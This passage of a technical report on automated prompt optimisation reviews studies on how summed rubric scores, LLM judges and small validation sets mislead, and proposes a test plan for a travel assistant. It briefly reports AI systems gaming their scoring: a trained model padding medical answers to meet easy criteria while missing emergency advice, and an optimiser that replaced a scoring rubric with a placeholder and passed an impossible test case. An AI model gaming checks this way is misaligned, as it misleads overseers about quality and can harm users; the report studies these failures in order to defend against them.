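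*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares some of these rules in model training. It trains Qwen3-4B using medical criteria, then uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the model's answers in two ways. Coverage measures how well the answers meet detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness measures whether they meet separate criteria written by doctors, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

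| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups that must pass as a whole | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the full list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the sum, the model learned to add material that met easy criteria. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, and a single overall score recovered slightly more. Different weights didn't help. More than 60% of the loss remained under every rule in the table, so the sum was only part of the problem. The paper's own method, which also rewrites the grouped criteria and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8.

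With the same criteria, the judge did better when it weighed them together into one overall score than when a program added up its separate verdicts. This is relevant to the choice between separate validators and a merged judge, because a merged judge can give a missed emergency more weight than any other failed item in a list of thirty. However, the evidence comes from model training, and the overall score recovered much less in science.

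The paper also describes a test that a developer could run before a prompt search. On answers to 300 medical cases, naming an extra item without explaining it raised the summed score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. For the travel assistant, a developer could delete the visa reminder from some good itineraries and see how far the score falls. If it barely falls, the optimiser can drop the reminder with almost no loss in score.

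A list with too many requirements of one kind can skew the total score in the same way as bad weights. In the chat experiments of Xia and colleagues, the total score rose during training while scores for conciseness fell, even though conciseness was among the criteria. They then gave each broad group of criteria equal influence, however many criteria it contained. The win rate on a separate chat benchmark, averaged over the last third of training, rose from 67.4% to 72.5%. Weighting groups equally would stop twelve requirements about content from outweighing two about tone, but it could also give a trivial group too much influence.

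Averages also hide changes in the outcomes of individual requests. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracked individual test items during prompt optimisation and found that up to 17 outcomes could change when the net change was only one item, as when a prompt fixes nine answers and breaks eight. Some of these changes were probably random, since outcomes also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Feedback on individual items reduced the number of changes in one experiment but didn't improve test accuracy.

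### Requirements that conflict

Suppose the feedback on the travel assistant's answers is that visa reminders are missing, and the optimiser adds three sentences about entry rules to the prompt. In the next round, the feedback is that the itineraries are long and stiff. The optimiser replaces the three sentences with "mention practical matters briefly", and most of the reminders disappear. If the scores for tone and length rise by more than the visa score falls, the average improves and the optimiser keeps the change.

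Darshan and Divekar studied how feedback on several criteria interacts, using judges that rate summaries on four criteria. As in TextGrad, one model criticised a judge's ratings, another suggested edits, and a third rewrote the judge's instructions. Here, the first model based its criticism on a comparison with experts' scores.

They varied the stage at which they combined the four criteria, from using a separate prompt and search for each criterion to handling all four together at every stage. They ran each version with and without a validation check that rejected revisions with larger rating errors, which gave ten set-ups. Each set-up had three runs of twelve steps, with 160 summaries for training and 480 for testing.

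The table shows the average correlation with the experts' ratings for the runs with the validation check. The best result is the highest average at any step. Darshan and Divekar later repeated these runs with newer DeepSeek V4 models.

| Where the criteria came together | Qwen3, start | Qwen3, best | DeepSeek V4, start | DeepSeek V4, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: separate prompts | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.287 | 0.403 |
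| Only in the final prompt | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| When rewriting the prompt | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.390 | 0.429 |
| When suggesting edits | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| From the first criticism | 0.285 | 0.296 | 0.383 | 0.409 |

With Qwen3, separate prompts gave the best result, and three of the four shared-prompt versions never beat their starting prompt. Removing the validation check could make results worse. When the criteria were combined at the rewriting stage without this check, the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step.

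One of the two problems Darshan and Divekar identified was that suggested edits became less focused when a single model covered all four criteria. The model that rewrote the prompt still followed these vaguer suggestions closely.

The best separate instructions also worked badly together. The combined prompt's correlation was 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284, even though Darshan and Divekar had chosen the instructions using the test data, which should have helped the combined prompt. One possible reason is that the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction had stayed at about four. They suggest that the long instruction drew attention away from the short one, but they didn't test this by making the lengths equal.

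The DeepSeek results weaken the case for separate prompts. The shared prompts gained less from optimisation, but they started much higher and all finished ahead of the separate ones. Suggestions that covered all four criteria were again much less specific, but the shared versions' best results differed by only 0.02. With three runs each, that difference is too small to show that vague feedback did much harm.

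These experiments optimised a judge's prompt, so their results apply only partly to the travel assistant. A judge's four ratings don't compete for space, but a longer visa section in an itinerary leaves less room for everything else, so conflicts between requirements could be worse, especially with twenty of them. COPRO-R would avoid the problem of vague comments because its search receives only a score, but its instructions still have to share a prompt. GEPA could face both problems if it received comments on every requirement at once.

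A developer can collect comments separately for each requirement and check the scores for the most important ones after every revision. When two requirements conflict, the prompt needs to state which takes priority, for example that an itinerary should stay under 400 words unless the visa rules need more space. A second model call could also add the visa reminder after the first has written the itinerary, though the answer would take longer. A generic judge might recognise a sensible compromise between detail and brevity, but its overall score wouldn't show that a shorter itinerary had lost its visa reminder.

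## Testing an optimised prompt with evidence the optimiser did not use

A developer can test an optimised prompt on requests that the optimiser did not use, with an evaluator that the optimiser did not use, or both.

### New inputs and new evaluators

Suppose a generic judge scores the travel assistant's new prompt higher than the original. The rise has three parts:

$$\text{rise in score} = \Delta J + \Delta g + \varepsilon$$

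Here $\Delta J$ is the change in true quality, $\Delta g$ is the change in the proxy gap, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score change that applies only to the requests used in the search, such as the effect of a lucky set of ratings. In an invented example, the score rises by 1.0 point: 0.3 from better itineraries, 0.4 from lively writing that the judge overrates, and 0.3 from luck. On new requests, the score would rise by about 0.7 with the same judge and by about 0.3 with an evaluator that does not overrate lively writing.

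A large part of an optimised prompt's gain can disappear on new inputs. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run that gained 15.6 points on the questions used for selection but lost 3.2 points on held-out questions. In the same study, two GEPA runs on maths problems kept a gain on held-out questions.

An optimised prompt can score better on new inputs, even with an exact evaluator, without improving performance on the wider task. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for chess puzzles, where a script compares the model's moves with the known solution. The best optimiser raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy on 559 held-out puzzles from 26.3% to 33.9%. The researchers then had the model play up to ten moves from each of ten openings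 against Stockfish, a strong chess program. Its average loss per move fell only from 0.56 to 0.53 of a pawn, which was not statistically significant. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game have no winning tactic to find. Similarly, an itinerary could pass more requirement checks without being easier to travel with.

### A deep-research agent

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026) separates these effects unusually well. Lumer, Sen and colleagues used GEPA to rewrite the two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. GPT-5.4 was the target model, and GPT-5.5 wrote the new prompts.

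The study used 24 tasks for training, 24 for choosing among candidate prompts and 500 for the final test, and no topic appeared in more than one set. If the sets had shared topics, a prompt containing facts from the training articles could have scored well in the test without making the agent better at research.

The score for a report was

$$R = a\,(0.25\,l + 0.30\,r + 0.30\,f + 0.15\,n).$$

The gate $a$ is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other terms are the shares of citations with a working link ($l$), a relevant source ($r$) and a source that supports the claim ($f$), and a score for correct numbering ($n$). Scripts calculate $l$ and $n$, and language models judge $r$ and $f$. A report with the correct answer and four working, correctly numbered citations, of which three are relevant and two support their claims, would score 0.775, or 0 if its answer were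 wrong.

Lumer and colleagues ran the whole search three times with different random seeds.

| Run | Gain on the 24 validation tasks | Gain on the 500 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The held-out gain was clearly above zero in every run, but on average it was half the validation gain. In the first run, the held-out score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with 287 tasks improving and 147 getting worse. Some of the largest losses occurred because the new prompt told the agent to put its answer first, and the agent committed to a wrong answer where it had hedged under the original prompt. On a sample of 200 tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 53% to 62%.

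Memorisation probably does not explain the lost half of the gain. GEPA had copied training questions and their answers into the prompt, where they took up nearly half of the text, but the new prompt gained only 0.090 on those same 24 questions, about as much as on new topics. The validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so the copied answers are unlikely to have raised the validation score.

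Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the selection noise described earlier, since the winner was chosen using a noisy judge's scores on 24 tasks. The size of the gap fits this explanation. The spread of the held-out results implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks, so the two gains in the first run are about two standard errors apart, even before allowing for GEPA's choice of the best of seven candidates. The researchers recommend a larger validation set but did not test one.

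They also varied the feedback that GEPA received. The average gain on 120 held-out tasks was 0.075 with comments on each part of the score and −0.021 with only the total. Lumer and colleagues call the separate comments the causal ingredient, which is a strong claim to base on two runs per version. One of the two runs without comments seems to have accepted no changes, so the negative average depends mostly on the other. The result still supports giving an optimiser feedback on each requirement, but it provides little evidence about how to score the candidates.

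Another test measured how much of the gain depended on the copied answers. When the researchers removed those answers and left only the general rules, the prompt kept 0.047 of the total gain of 0.083 on 100 tasks. They present this version as a recipe that a person could have written by hand. However, they made it by trimming the optimised prompt, so it doesn't show that someone would have thought of the rules without the search.

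The checks on the judges were much smaller than the test. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations (the results table lists 45) without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judge of factual support agreed with 80% of the labels, and was too generous in seven of its nine errors. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, rescored 12 tasks, and its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. With so few tasks, the standard error is probably around 0.09, so neither gain is clearly above zero.

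The human labels also can't show whether the judges were more generous to the new prompt's reports. That would require enough human-labelled reports from both prompts to compare the judges' error rates on each.

### Changing the judge

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a change of judge on a much larger scale. They used one judge to optimise prompts for Swiss law exam questions, then scored answers to 2,541 held-out questions with that judge and with another. The table shows the gains over the original prompt on a 100-point scale.

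| Target model | Tuned and scored with DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned with DeepSeek-V3, scored with Qwen3-32B | Tuned and scored with Qwen3-32B | Tuned with Qwen3-32B, scored with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 2.31 | 5.45 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 1.00 | 4.20 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.21 | 6.51 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 5.77 | 6.74 | 12.06 |

Every optimised prompt still showed a gain when the other judge scored it, so the gains did not come only from one model's quirks. The prompts tuned with DeepSeek-V3 always gained less under the other judge, while two of those tuned with Qwen3-32B gained more. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen's leniency. Qwen's comments led to general advice on structure, whereas those from the stricter DeepSeek led to narrow rules about particular legal provisions. This explanation is plausible but uncertain,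 because the two judges differ in many ways besides strictness and each combination had only one optimisation run.

A prompt tuned with a panel of judges did worse, gaining 0.99 points with Qwen as the judge and losing 0.78 with DeepSeek. Even a gain under both judges would not show that a lawyer would prefer the new answers.

A developer can also test a judge before the search, using prompts of known quality. Wu and colleagues gave PDO's judge twenty prompts whose accuracy they had already measured. On an object-tracking task, the search chose the second-best prompt. On a geometric-shapes task, the prompt it chose ranked between sixth and eighth, however many comparisons it made.

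### Rules for accepting an edit

A final test comes too late to stop a bad edit from shaping the rest of the search. In Wahi's field report, a program therefore checks each edit before it applies it. It rejects an edit that

- adds more than one example;
- changes more than two instructions, or five when the prompt needs restructuring;
- tells the target model to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services;
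- stops the prompt from parsing or changes the required output format.

A language model then reviews the edit for problems such as rules that fit only one test case, but its approval can't overrule a rejection by the program. Finally, the program reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds of editing.

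| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell | 6 |
| Forbidden instruction to use tools | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Scoring rubric replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| Passed a test case made impossible on purpose | 1 |

Rerunning the tests was the most useful check, because it caught the six edits that lowered the pass rate after passing both the program's checks and the reviewing model's. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples were partly due to a set-up mistake, as the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples but the program allowed only one.

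The total slightly overstates what the rules caught, because it includes the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says elsewhere the automatic process accepted until a person noticed it. There was also no comparison without the rules, and nobody counted the bad edits that got through. The edit that deleted correct tax rules, for example, could have satisfied every check, because it was small, kept the format and raised the pass rate.

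Only one of Wahi's suites had a sizeable holdout, with 81 training cases and 19 test cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases (nine more passes) and 10.5 points on the test cases (two more passes). Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalises. However, if only two test results changed, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve by chance one time in four. The other holdouts had four to eight cases, too few to detect anything but a very large drop in the pass rate.

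### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimised prompt may depend on the target model used in the search. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified version of GEPA, then used them on three other models. The tasks were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and algebra proofs that a program can verify. The table compares the optimised prompts with a hand-written prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

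| Model | Algebra, hand-written | Algebra, optimised | GPQA, hand-written | GPQA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.2% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.2% | 61.1% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| GLM 5 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |

The optimised prompts did worse than the hand-written ones for GLM 5 on algebra and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tasks. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the search found habits that suit one model and often fail on others. But every score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests 36 questions per task. Each of the three losses would then be a difference of one question, as would each of DeepSeek's two gains. Across the other three models, the optimised prompts led to four more correct answers in total than the hand-written ones.

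Lesort and colleagues provide stronger evidence, with 559 puzzles and three runs for each combination. They moved seven optimised prompts to other models, which gave 49 pairs. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. A prompt from Jev 1.13, a much weaker player that picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than any prompt optimised on DeepSeek itself. (The researchers chose the seven prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, which probably exaggerates the gains a little.)

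In other studies, how well prompts transfer between models depends on the task. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), sets of creative-writing prompts moved to a new model kept 84% to 112% of the gains in variety and novelty achieved by prompts made for that model. A developer who changes models therefore needs to retest the optimised prompt alongside the original, just as after an update to the same model.

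### A test plan for the travel assistant

The following plan uses 360 travel requests. The numbers are choices for this example, not an established standard.

1. **Divide the requests by destination.** The developer sets aside 60 for training, 100 for choosing a prompt and 200 for the final test, and keeps each destination in one set. At least 80 of the final requests are for trips abroad, so that visa reminders come up often enough to measure.
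2. **Run the search three times with different random seeds.** The requirement checks score every candidate, and the program rejects edits that break the output format or remove the ban on bookings. The developer picks one winner using the 100 selection requests.
3. **Check the validators on the winner.** People review 40 visa verdicts for the original prompt and 40 for the winner, without knowing which prompt produced each itinerary. If the validator wrongly passes more of the winner's itineraries, part of the gain is false, and the developer repairs the validator and repeats the selection.
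4. **Fix the prompt, the checks and the decision rule.** The rule could require more visa reminders, no booking offers, no clear fall in any other important requirement, and no clear human preference for the original.
5. **Run both prompts on the 200 final requests.** Validators check the requirements, and scripts record length and cost. For each request, a person compares the two itineraries in random order, without knowing which prompt produced which, and checks that any visa advice is correct.

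Step 5 follows advice in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of ways to make web content appear in AI-generated answers. The survey recommends hiding which version is which, randomising their order, checking automatic judges against people, and keeping one measure that needs no judge. It also recommends that the judge and the writer come from different model families. At five minutes a pair, the human comparisons take about 17 hours. A second person could repeat 40 of them to show how often people disagree.

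Suppose visa reminders rise from 60% to 80% on the 80 trips abroad. The 95% margin of error on that 20-point rise is about 14 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be as small as 6 points. With only 12 such trips, the margin would be about 36 points, and the same rise would be weak evidence of improvement. If neither prompt offers a booking in 200 answers, the true rate for each could still be as high as 1.5%. If people prefer the new itineraries in 116 of 200 pairs (58%), the true rate is plausibly between 51% and 65%, which is fairly convincing evidence of a small preference.

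Other combinations of results would need different responses.

| Result on the final requests | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The checks show no gain, although they did during selection | The earlier gain was mostly luck or suited only those requests | Keep the original prompt |
| The checks improve and people prefer the new itineraries | The requirements and overall quality both improved | Use the new prompt |
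| The checks improve but people prefer the original itineraries | The list misses something, or the checks reward padding | Read the pairs the new prompt lost and add the missing requirement |
| The checks stay flat but people prefer the new itineraries | The prompt improved something outside the list, perhaps only style | Use it if the visa advice is correct and no important requirement got worse |
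| The average improves but visa reminders fall | Other requirements hid the loss | Reject the prompt |

The developer can use the final set only once to decide whether to release a prompt. Anyone who reads the lost pairs and revises the prompt has learned from those requests, so a second test on them would not be independent. If a useless revision had a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance of at least one false success in ten independent attempts would be 40%. After a failed test, the 200 requests can join the training set, and the next candidate needs a new final set.
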